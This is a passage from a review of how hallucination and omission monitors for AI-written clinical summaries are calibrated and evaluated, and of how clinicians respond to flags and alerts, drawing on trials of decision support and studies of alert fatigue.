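The monitor prompts GPT-5-mini five times to check whether the source supports a summary sentence. "Supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the average is the sentence's support score. The monitor flags every sentence with a score of λ or less, so a higher λ means more flags.

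To choose λ, the researchers need n summaries in which somebody has already labelled the hallucinations. For each summary they define a loss, which is 1 if at least one hallucinated sentence has no flag and 0 otherwise. A summary with three hallucinations and two flags on them therefore counts as a complete failure. If m(λ) is the number of summaries that fail at threshold λ, and α is the highest acceptable failure rate, they choose the smallest λ for which

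(m(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a hospital has 50 labelled summaries and wants a failure rate of at most 15%. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Threshold λ | Summaries that fail | Simple failure rate | (m + 1) / 51 | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 | 22% | 23.5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14% | 15.7% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 10% | 11.8% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4% | 5.9% | 22% |

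The rule requires a threshold of 0.6, even though only 14% of the summaries fail at 0.5. The extra 1 in the rule counts the next patient's summary as a failure in advance, which makes up for choosing the threshold on the same 50 summaries used to measure its failure rate. The proof assumes that the new summary comes from the same population as the labelled ones, so that it could equally well have been any of the 51. Under that condition, the chance that it contains an unflagged hallucination is at most 15% on average.

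The correction matters most for small samples and strict limits. A 15% limit requires at least six labelled summaries, because five with no failures still give 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%. A 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled summaries with no failures, unless the monitor flags everything.

### What a 15% limit costs

The researchers tested the method on five kinds of summary written by Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. In each of 100 random splits, they chose thresholds on 70% of the documents and tested on the rest. The last column is estimated from the published averages by multiplying the base rate by the sensitivity and dividing by the share of sentences flagged. For the X-ray summaries, that is 6.6% × 82.9% / 24.4%, or about 22%.

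| Type of summary | Sentences flagged | Hallucinations caught | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits, from conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 28% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 39% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% | 22% |
| Hospital discharges, from many notes | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% | 36% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% | 49% |

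The method's guarantee held on all five. A clinician would check between 8% and 24% of the sentences and see 83% to 95% of the hallucinations. But in every row, more than half of the flags are false. Under the invented costs used earlier for the notes from Asgari and colleagues, hallucination flags were worth reviewing if at least 23% were right. The flags on X-ray summaries would fall just short of 23%, and the others would meet it.

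The same limit demands more of a detector when documents are long. The discharge summaries averaged about 36 sentences and three hallucinations each, so the monitor had to catch 95% of the hallucinations to keep the failure rate below 15%. The X-ray summaries had about five sentences and one hallucination for every three summaries, and catching 83% was more than enough. (The X-ray failure rate is far below the limit probably because the support scores come in steps of 0.1, so a slightly lower threshold can release many sentences at once.)

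Common ways of choosing a threshold did worse. Many detectors come with a default of 0.5, which missed the 15% target in 5 of the 7 combinations of detector and dataset, with failure rates of 15.8% to 19.6%. One of the two combinations that met the target flagged 58% of the sentences in X-ray summaries, but after calibration it met the target by flagging 40%. Another common choice is the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. With three alternative detectors, this threshold missed the target in 22 of 30 tests of hallucination and omission flags. With one detector, 71% of the discharge summaries contained an unflagged hallucination.

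Calibration cannot make a weak detector efficient. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B on two datasets, the method stayed within its limit by flagging every sentence. A hospital could keep patient data in the building by running a language model on its own computers, but it has to check how many sentences the method must flag with that model to stay within the limit.

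The researchers also applied the same limit to whole documents by withholding any summary whose support scores were too low. This kept the failure rate close to or below 15%. Flagging sentences leaves the clinician with a usable draft, but the document-level method rejected 28% to 84% of the summaries. In the worst case, it discarded 73% of those that contained no hallucination.

### Where the guarantee stops

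The 15% limit is an average and doesn't hold for every group of patients. Suppose nine in ten summaries at a hospital are short. If 8% of the short summaries and 78% of the long ones contained an unflagged hallucination, the hospital would still meet the limit, and the long ones may belong to the sickest patients. The limit is also an average over all the samples the hospital might have used for calibration, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low.

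The loss also doesn't reflect how severe errors are. The method allows severity weights, but the researchers had no clinically validated ones. They chose a 15% limit as a moderate example and suggest a lower one where errors have serious consequences, as in medication plans.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which GPT-5 provided. On the visit summaries, GPT-5 marked only about half of the sentences that clinicians considered hallucinated. In one example, about a man with heart failure, it labelled an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report changes to the physician as unsupported. It accepted another sentence that said he should be monitored for changes in his condition and report concerns to the physician. GPT-5-mini gave both sentences a support score of 0.1, so the monitor flagged both, and the second flag counts as false.

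Some of the false flags would therefore count as correct under clinicians' labels. If the monitor flagged its usual share of sentences in the 15 visit summaries that two clinicians labelled, its precision there would be roughly 35% to 45% instead of 28%. Across all 46 documents with clinicians' labels, the monitor caught 88% of the hallucinations they marked. But it missed a hallucination in three or four of the 15 visit summaries (20% to 27%), depending on which clinician's labels are used. The sample is too small to show that the true rate is above 15%.

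Mistakes that the labelling model and the detector share do the most damage, because calibration cannot reveal them. The researchers simulated such mistakes by removing hallucination labels from sentences that GPT-5-mini had rated as supported. On the discharge summaries, the failure rate rose from 12.8% to 27%. Some shared mistakes are likely, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are from the same family. A hospital can avoid this problem by paying clinicians to label its calibration set.

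A change of setting can also break the guarantee. When the researchers chose the threshold on short discharge summaries and applied it to long ones, the failure rate was 17.5%. A new summarising model also requires a new calibration, and the resulting threshold may be much less practical. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini writing the summaries, the monitor had to flag 37% to 62% of the sentences to meet the same limit, and at 62% a clinician may as well read the whole summary. The researchers suggest that these models write more sentences that GPT-5-mini rates as only partly supported.

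### Applying a limit to omissions

For omissions, *CARE* highlights sentences in the source rather than in the summary. GPT-5-mini scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to omit it, and the clinician sees the sentences that pass both thresholds. The limit applies to the average share of a document's omissions that the monitor fails to highlight. Missing one of 20 omissions counts as a loss of 0.05 rather than a complete failure, because one missed fact in a long record is hard to avoid.

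A developer has to calibrate the two thresholds together. When the researchers set a valid threshold for importance and then added an uncalibrated one for missing content, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. Their joint method tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that highlight the most text. It stops at the first pair for which it cannot show with 95% confidence that the loss is below 15%. The method needs at least 19 labelled documents, because 19 is the smallest n for which 0.85ⁿ is below 0.05. With fewer, the monitor highlights the entire source.

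The method met its target on all five datasets and caught 89% to 92% of omissions. It highlighted less than 30% of the source on X-ray reports and clinic conversations, but 62% to 72% on the three kinds of long document. For the average discharge, that meant 236 of 359 sentences, which leaves most of the text to review. In a small reader study, three clinicians did notice more omissions with the highlights. The target limits the average share of omissions missed, so meeting it does not mean that every omission in a typical summary is caught. At least one omission went unhighlighted in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

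### How often the flags themselves are wrong

Without calibration or clinicians' labels, a hospital may not know how many of its flags are right. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 284 of the checker's 606 rejections were true hallucinations. Of the rest, 235 were plain mistakes by the checker, 50 were claims that were correct according to some other source, and 37 were claims that followed a different edition of the guideline. A cardiologist might well want a flag on advice from an old edition. Counting those 37 flags as correct would raise precision from 47% to 53%, so a hospital should decide what counts as a correct flag before it measures precision.

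Agreement between different searches helped to identify the better flags. The checker ran with four retrieval set-ups, which cut the guidelines into larger or smaller passages and restricted the search in different ways. The 606 rejections came from 160 distinct claims:

| Set-ups in which the checker rejected the claim | Claims | True hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| 2 | 35 | 8 (23%) |
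| 3 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| 4 | 55 | 31 (56%) |

Staff could set the threshold by the number of set-ups in which a claim fails. If they reviewed only claims that failed in all four, they would check 55 claims instead of 160, but would see only 31 of the 59 hallucinations.

A single run of a set-up caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations, while three runs of the same set-up together caught 71% to 80%. Of the hallucinations that a set-up caught at least once, it caught about 12% in all three runs. Accepting a flag from any run therefore raises sensitivity, but also adds any new false flags from the extra runs. Requiring all three runs to agree would miss nearly all the hallucinations.

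These percentages leave out hallucinations that no run flagged. The researchers used the internist's check of accepted claims to estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. If so, the 284 correct flags covered about 39% of all errors, with a range of 23% to 75%. Only one internist confirmed the labels, and many of the hallucinations were small deviations, such as a slightly wrong numerical cutoff, that a second expert might have judged differently.

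### Using a second model to sort the flags

A second model can filter a detector's flags before anyone sees them, as with the claims about heart guidelines. Ren did this to evaluate the Zanzibar assistant. Lynx-70B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, checked each answer against the relevant guideline passages. Its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57 because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. GPT-5 then reviewed every flagged answer and sorted it by cause. Only contradictions of the passages and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

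For the version of the assistant that Ren chose, GPT-5 found 44 contradictions and 55 unsupported additions in 2,989 answers, a rate of 3.3%. It classified 26 other flags as omissions and 7 as refusals. (These counts imply a precision higher than 0.57, as do the counts for most of the other versions, and Ren doesn't explain the difference.) Sorting the flags makes them more useful even when it doesn't remove any, because a midwife would respond differently to a wrong dose than to an answer that left something out.

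A second pass over the flags cannot recover errors that the detector missed. To estimate how many it missed, GPT-5 reread 50 unflagged answers for each version. Extrapolating from those answers raised the chosen version's hallucination rate from 3.3% to 23%. Ren considers the higher figure unreliable because GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it wasn't in the three passages provided, and long answers contain more such advice. That criticism is fair, since the same method gave a rate of 96% for a much larger model with the lowest rate of confirmed hallucinations. But without a reliable estimate of missed errors, the detector's sensitivity is unknown. If 23% were right, the two-step check would have found only about one hallucination in seven.

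The check was part of the evaluation and does not run in the app, which has to work offline on a phone or tablet. No clinician has confirmed GPT-5's sorting. A hospital with a reliable connection could use the same design, but it would have to label a sample of unflagged answers as well as flagged ones to find out what the system misses.

### A yes-or-no flag or a number

Developers also have to decide whether to show readers a flag or the underlying score. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, July 2026) compared the two on 500 chest X-rays, with an AI agent as the reader. A specialised image model assessed each X-ray for eight findings, such as fluid around a lung, and the agent, running on GPT-5.1, either accepted each assessment or ordered a further check.

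To measure uncertainty, the image model processed each X-ray 30 times with random parts of its network switched off. If the results varied widely, its assessment was less reliable. Some of the agent's prompts contained the model's prediction and the spread of the results, along with typical values for comparison. Others contained only a label, "elevated risk" or "normal", which a simple statistical model assigned from the same two numbers.

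| | Raw numbers | Yes-or-no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Image model's errors that the agent sent for a check | 63% | 79% |
| Less reliable findings that it sent for a check | 66% | 84% |
| Less reliable findings on which it accepted a wrong assessment | 8.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the improvement came from the agent ordering more checks. With the flag, it accepted 16% of the less reliable findings instead of 34%. If it had chosen the extra checks at random, the share of wrong assessments it accepted would have fallen from 8.5% to about 4.0%. The further drop to 2.7% suggests that the flag also helped it choose which findings to check.

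However, the experiment did not compare a flag with a calibrated probability. The spread of 30 results is not a chance of error, and an agent has to work out how to combine it with the prediction. The researchers had already done this for the flag, using labelled X-rays. An agent that saw "40% chance of error" might have done as well as one that saw the flag.

The flag also fixes one threshold for everybody. Hauke and colleagues used the threshold that maximises Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This gives the greatest net benefit only if the break-even precision equals the base rate. In the clinic where 6% of messages were hazardous and the break-even precision was about 11%, it would produce too many flags. A clinic with a calibrated probability could set its own threshold, or change it when the review queue is full.

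Clinicians may also respond differently from GPT-5.1, and none took part in the study. The agent followed the flags closely, whereas a radiologist might tire of them. She can also use information the agent lacked, such as how the patient looks today. A number might help her decide which of two flagged findings to check first, or she might find it as hard to interpret as the agent did. One option is to show a calibrated probability beside the flag, but the study did not test this.

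## Getting reviewers to act on flags

Unlike the AI agent in the chest X-ray experiment, a doctor may stop responding to flags, but she also corrects some errors that nobody flagged. The value of a flag therefore depends on the gap between r₁, the chance that staff correct a flagged error, and r₀, the chance that they would have corrected it without the flag. The message example used assumed values of 70% for r₁ and 10% for r₀. Several recent studies give a rough idea of r₀, but there is very little evidence about r₁.

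### What clinicians catch without flags

In September 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a test of whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). They did no better when the stakes were higher, which suggests that a busy doctor who skims past trivial slips may also miss a wrong dose. Ashoo points out that the study used simulated encounters and that experienced doctors may do better.

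The chance of catching an error also depends on its type. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint, describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from templates or that a language model drafted and clinicians edited. Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had AI drafts, and clinicians changed 48 of these. They removed 18 of the 22 additions unsupported by the record (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

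An invented detail may look odd to a doctor who has just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces the right term and can read just as well. For example, "MS" in a chart can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis or morphine sulphate. Writing "severe" instead of "moderate" is more like a wrong expansion, so the doctors in this trial might well have missed it.

These figures affect what a monitor should look for. If a flag raised the chance of correction to 90% for both types of error, doctors would correct 8 more of every 100 unsupported additions flagged and 63 more of every 100 wrong expansions. A detector good at finding unsupported additions would therefore mostly repeat work the doctors already do well. With only 22 errors of each type, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

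None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was seriously consequential, so the missed errors may not have mattered much. But finding none in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on notes for 50 cases. The unedited AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, and the notes physicians had edited scored 4.23. The difference is small, and the edited notes were still more complete than those the physicians wrote by hand (4.03). But the drop shows that reviewers sometimes remove things that belonged in the note, which is a reason not to send them correct text for review.

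### How wrong advice affects trained doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary medical references or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

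| | Correct advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

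The trial doesn't show how much of this drop is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. A physician who recognised and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have been at a disadvantage, because she had to find the diagnosis herself. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by including a group that saw no AI explanation. Among its 111 medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. So wrong advice can be worse than no advice, at least among beginners.

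For the same reason, a flag on the wrong recommendations couldn't have brought the Pakistani physicians back to 90.5%. At best, they would have disregarded ChatGPT and diagnosed the case as well as they could on their own. The trial didn't measure how well they diagnosed without ChatGPT, so we can't calculate how much a perfect flag would have helped.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training in AI isn't enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Ashoo also concludes from it that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show that because every participant had the training.

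### A small test of flags on summaries

*CARE* reports one of the few experiments on whether flags change what readers do. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, did 75 reviews of AI-written summaries, 37 with flags and 38 without. They highlighted source sentences that they considered important and missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
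| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Hallucinated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The first row was the study's main measure. It counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. One of the three clinicians highlighted only 33% of the omissions when she had flags, but her reviews scored 68% on this measure. Even random flags would have raised the score. The software flagged about 25 sentences per review, roughly 30% of the source. If it had picked them at random, it would have covered about 30% of the omissions that the clinicians missed, raising the total from 50% to about 65%. So the software's ability to find omissions accounts for only about half of the rise to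 79%.

The second row is closer to r₁ and r₀. All three clinicians highlighted more omissions with flags, but the average gain of 9.9 points could be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of improvement). Highlighting missing information also doesn't add it to the summary. GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries and found that editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without flags.

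The result for hallucinations is less encouraging. In the reviews with flags, the clinicians edited 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags don't explain the rise from 47% to 56%. If r₁ were 51% and r₀ were 47%, a flag would raise the chance of correction by only four points, and with the other values from the message example, reviewing flags would not be worthwhile even if every flag were right. But judging by the average error rates, the reviews with flags contained only about 40 hallucinated sentences, far too few to estimate a difference of this size.

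These clinicians also had unusual reasons to look closely, since they knew what the software was for, had no patients waiting, and were there to find missing content. One rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, so a flag on a particular sentence made little difference to that clinician. The study also used an earlier version of the system. It shows that flags can help a reader notice more omissions in the same amount of time, but not that the patient ends up with a better summary.

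### When an override is the right decision

Hospitals have much more experience with prescription alerts, which warn a doctor about an allergy, a drug interaction or a dose. Doctors override most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. For drug-allergy alerts, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found rates of over 90% in some systems. At a large hospital in Alabama in 2023, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026).

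Many overrides are good decisions, although people often cite such numbers as proof of alert fatigue. For example, a doctor should dismiss an alert about a recorded penicillin allergy if the patient has since taken penicillin several times without a reaction. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts compared the overrides with guidelines and patients' charts and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. One American study of outpatient care shows how much this share can vary by type of alert. The last column is calculated from the other two.

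| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

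A perfect reviewer would accept every correct flag from a hallucination monitor and dismiss every false one, so her override rate would be one minus the monitor's precision. The estimated precision of *CARE*'s hallucination flags was between 22% and 49%, depending on the type of summary, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 51% to 78% of them. If a hospital told its doctors to dismiss fewer than that, they would have to change correct sentences. The hospital should instead measure how often they dismiss correct flags.

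Expert judgments of overrides have their own weaknesses. The share of drug-interaction overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies, which suggests that the experts applied different standards as well as judging different alerts. They also relied partly on the reasons doctors gave for overriding, which may mean little. Physicians at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

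It is also unclear how much harm overrides do. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study, adverse reactions after an override were uncommon. However, Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried a six-fold higher risk of an adverse drug event.

### How each extra alert weakens the others

Doctors might ignore alerts because they get too many at once or have seen the same one too often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call these explanations cognitive overload and desensitisation. If doctors are overloaded, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts, but if they have become used to an alert, changing its appearance might be enough.

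The researchers examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They included 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The results mostly support overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. For every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a busy practice alone didn't explain the problem. To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance over time. But six reminders is a small sample, and they cite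 another study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If extra reminders really cause the 30% drop, adding more soon becomes self-defeating. The table assumes clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit, which is close to the study's averages.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
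|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |
| 6 | 7% | 41 |

After the third reminder, each additional one lowers the total number that clinicians act on. The break-even formula leaves this out because it treats r₁ as fixed. Suppose a monitor raises three flags per note, of which 1.5 are right on average, and clinicians fix 70% of the errors it correctly flags, or about 1.05 per note. At a lower threshold, it raises five flags, of which 1.9 are right. If each extra flag lowers the response rate by 30%, clinicians now fix only 34% of those errors, or 0.65 per note. A hospital should therefore set the threshold somewhat higher than the formula gives.

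However, the study was observational, and clinicians who ignore reminders may get more repeats partly because they ignore them. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a flu vaccine, the patient is still unvaccinated and the reminder is likely to reappear at the next visit. The study also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple theory of overload.

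Who receives the alert may also matter. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they accepted only 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for physicians. Few of these alerts would have been accepted even if they had all gone to nurse practitioners.

### Trusting text that has no flag

Readers can also trust a detector too much and stop checking the text it doesn't flag. In the earlier X-ray example, this was enough to make a fairly precise detector do more harm than good.

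In two experiments with older software, people seem to have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. In 2017, David Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students write prescriptions in a simulated system. When the software failed to warn them about dangerous prescriptions, the students missed more of these errors than they did without it. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared groups of mammogram readers with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The readers with the software were less likely to detect cancers that it had left unmarked.

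*CARE*'s reader study was designed for another purpose, but its figures can also be used to check whether flags make clinicians less careful with the unflagged parts of AI-written summaries. The software flagged 56.7% of the omissions. Clinicians caught about 52% of the unflagged omissions (22.3% of all omissions, out of the 43.3% left unflagged), close to the 50% they caught in reviews without any flags. (They highlighted about 67% of the flagged omissions.) They also edited 58% of the unflagged hallucinated sentences, compared with 47% of all hallucinated sentences in the reviews without flags. Neither comparison suggests that the flags made them less careful.

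This is only weak reassurance. The unflagged errors may have been easier or harder to spot than average, and three people who helped develop a monitor know better than most that it misses things. Someone who has used it for months without seeing a miss may well become less careful. *CARE* lists over-reliance among the things a future trial should measure.

The display should not encourage reviewers to assume that unflagged sentences are correct. A green tick on every unflagged sentence would suggest that somebody had confirmed it. A note that the monitor misses about one hallucination in ten and doesn't look for omissions would help reviewers see what they still have to check. The note may not work for long, though, since people may stop reading it just as they stop reading alerts.

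### Removing flags that nobody needs

The most obvious remedy for alert fatigue is to show fewer, better alerts. At the Alabama hospital, only 9.7% of the drug-allergy alerts concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record. The others concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

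The lower figure is easier to defend because it covers patients who received the drug after their allergy was recorded, which suggests that they can tolerate it. The remaining 18% received it only before then, and that dose may have caused the reaction in some of them.

Even so, suppressing all alerts about drugs that the patient had received before would remove two thirds of the alerts that changed an order. Prescribers accepted 1,074 of the alerts in 2023, and 718 of those concerned such drugs. Those changes may have been unnecessary, but the study didn't check.

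Precision may also help less than expected if good alerts stay mixed in with bad ones. Prescribers overrode 98.7% of exact-match alerts, about the same as for the rest, and 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions. They may have dismissed the alerts out of habit, or nearly all of the alerts may have been safe to override. If it was habit, adding a few excellent alerts to the same pop-up window would achieve little until the hospital removed the poor ones.

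Reducing repeated flags is a good place to start. The Alabama hospital's alerts averaged 11 per patient, and in New York about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. A hallucination monitor could easily have the same problem, because a hospital may generate a new summary of the same chart before every visit. If a physician has confirmed the valve grade against the ultrasound, the monitor should store her decision and not flag that sentence again until a new ultrasound arrives. Copied notes also cause repeats within a single document. In the long discharge records that *CARE* tested, about 19% of the highlighted sentences repeated content that the software had already highlighted.

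### Showing the evidence

If a flag is labeled only "probably wrong", the physician has to look for the evidence herself. If the monitor also shows the line of the ultrasound report that contains "moderate", she can check the sentence in seconds. In the message example, cutting the burden of a review to a quarter would lower the break-even precision from 11% to about 5%. False flags would also annoy her less, which may help keep her responding to flags.

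The evidence shown with a flag should be a quotation from the record rather than a model's explanation. In Teng and colleagues' study, students did worse with misleading explanations and did not improve significantly with correct ones. A monitor that explains its flags would probably produce plausible explanations for the false ones too, and a physician who believed one might change a correct grade. A dated quotation from the ultrasound report is harder to misread, and it will often show when a flag is false.

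Quotations help less when the error is in the reasoning. Ashoo distinguishes checking that a source contains a claim, that the model has interpreted the source correctly, and that its conclusion follows from all the sources and suits the patient. A physician can check the valve grade just by looking at the source. If a summary recommends surgery based on several accurate quotations, she may have to redo the reasoning to know whether the recommendation is right, so a flag saves her little work.

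None of the studies above compared flags with and without a quotation from the source. The main reason to show the quotation is that it saves reviewers time.

### Showing the flag at the right moment

The best-known example of the effect of timing is Infer, a program that Facebook uses to find bugs in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was introduced. At first, the team ran Infer on the existing code and sent developers lists of bugs. The developers fixed almost none of them. The team then made Infer comment on each change during code review, before the change became part of the main code. Developers now fixed over 70% of the reported bugs, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

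The researchers give two reasons. A developer whose change is under review is still thinking about that code, whereas a report about old code makes her stop her current work and remember how the old code works. Also, a comment on a change automatically goes to the developer who wrote the change, while somebody has to work out who should deal with a bug in old code.

The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two sets of bugs weren't the same. Bugs in code that has run for years without trouble may be real but hardly matter, which would give developers less reason to fix them. Even so, the difference between almost nothing and 70% is much larger than any effect of flags in the medical studies above.

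In a hospital, the equivalent of the bug list is a weekly report of probable errors in notes that doctors have already signed. By then the physician has moved on to other patients, and the cardiologist may already have acted on the wrong valve grade. A flag that appears while the physician is reading the summary or about to sign the note reaches her while she still has the case in mind. *CARE* suggests preparing the flags before the clinician starts her review, because scoring a long record takes a lot of computation. Scoring the longest records tested took over 600,000 tokens and cost about $0.87 per document, compared with less than a cent for an X-ray report.

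But good timing can't make up for poor precision. Drug-allergy alerts reach prescribers as they write an order and interrupt it until they respond. That timing is nearly ideal by Infer's standard, yet the Alabama prescribers still overrode almost 99% of the alerts.

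## What trials of hospital alerts show

Drug-allergy alerts are one form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, assessments or advice about a particular patient. Much of it works like a flag-only monitor, detecting a problem such as failing kidneys and leaving the staff to deal with it. Hospitals have tested such software in controlled trials for decades. Some trials counted deaths, so they can show how much patients benefit from correct alerts.

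### How much a typical alert changes

Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed randomised trials to find out what makes decision support succeed. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support*, they covered 70 studies and found four features that independently predicted better practice. The advice appeared automatically in the clinician's normal work, came at the time and place of the decision, was produced by a computer, and recommended an action instead of only giving an assessment. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 94% significantly improved clinical practice. This is discouraging for a monitor that only flags outputs as probably wrong, because it gives an assessment without recommending an action.

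Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) found in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points across 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. In the typical control group 39% of patients received it, so decision support would bring that to about 45%. Thirty of the trials also reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a target blood pressure, which improved by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

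These results are compatible with the 94% because Kawamoto and colleagues counted systems with a statistically significant improvement, and a large trial can detect a very small one. The reviews disagree about recommendations, however. Kwan and colleagues included only on-screen software that clinicians saw in their ordinary record system while treating the patient, so most of their trials already had the other three features. The table shows how much more the care improved in trials whose software had a given feature than in trials without it.

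| Feature of the software | Extra improvement, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician must acknowledge the alert and give a reason | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| Clinician can order the recommended action from the alert | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| Alert interrupts the clinician | 3.2 | −0.4 to 6.7 |
| Designers considered alert fatigue | 1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |
| Software recommends an action | 0 | −4.4 to 4.5 |

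None of these comparisons is randomised, even though most of the trials are. A hospital that builds an order button into its alerts may also have better software staff, or may have chosen a problem that is easy to fix. Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of the software, so about one would look significant by chance. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and the features the team examined did not explain why.

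Asking for a reason has somewhat better support than the rest, because Kawamoto and colleagues also found direct experimental evidence for it. However, the prescribers in Alabama often chose a meaningless reason.

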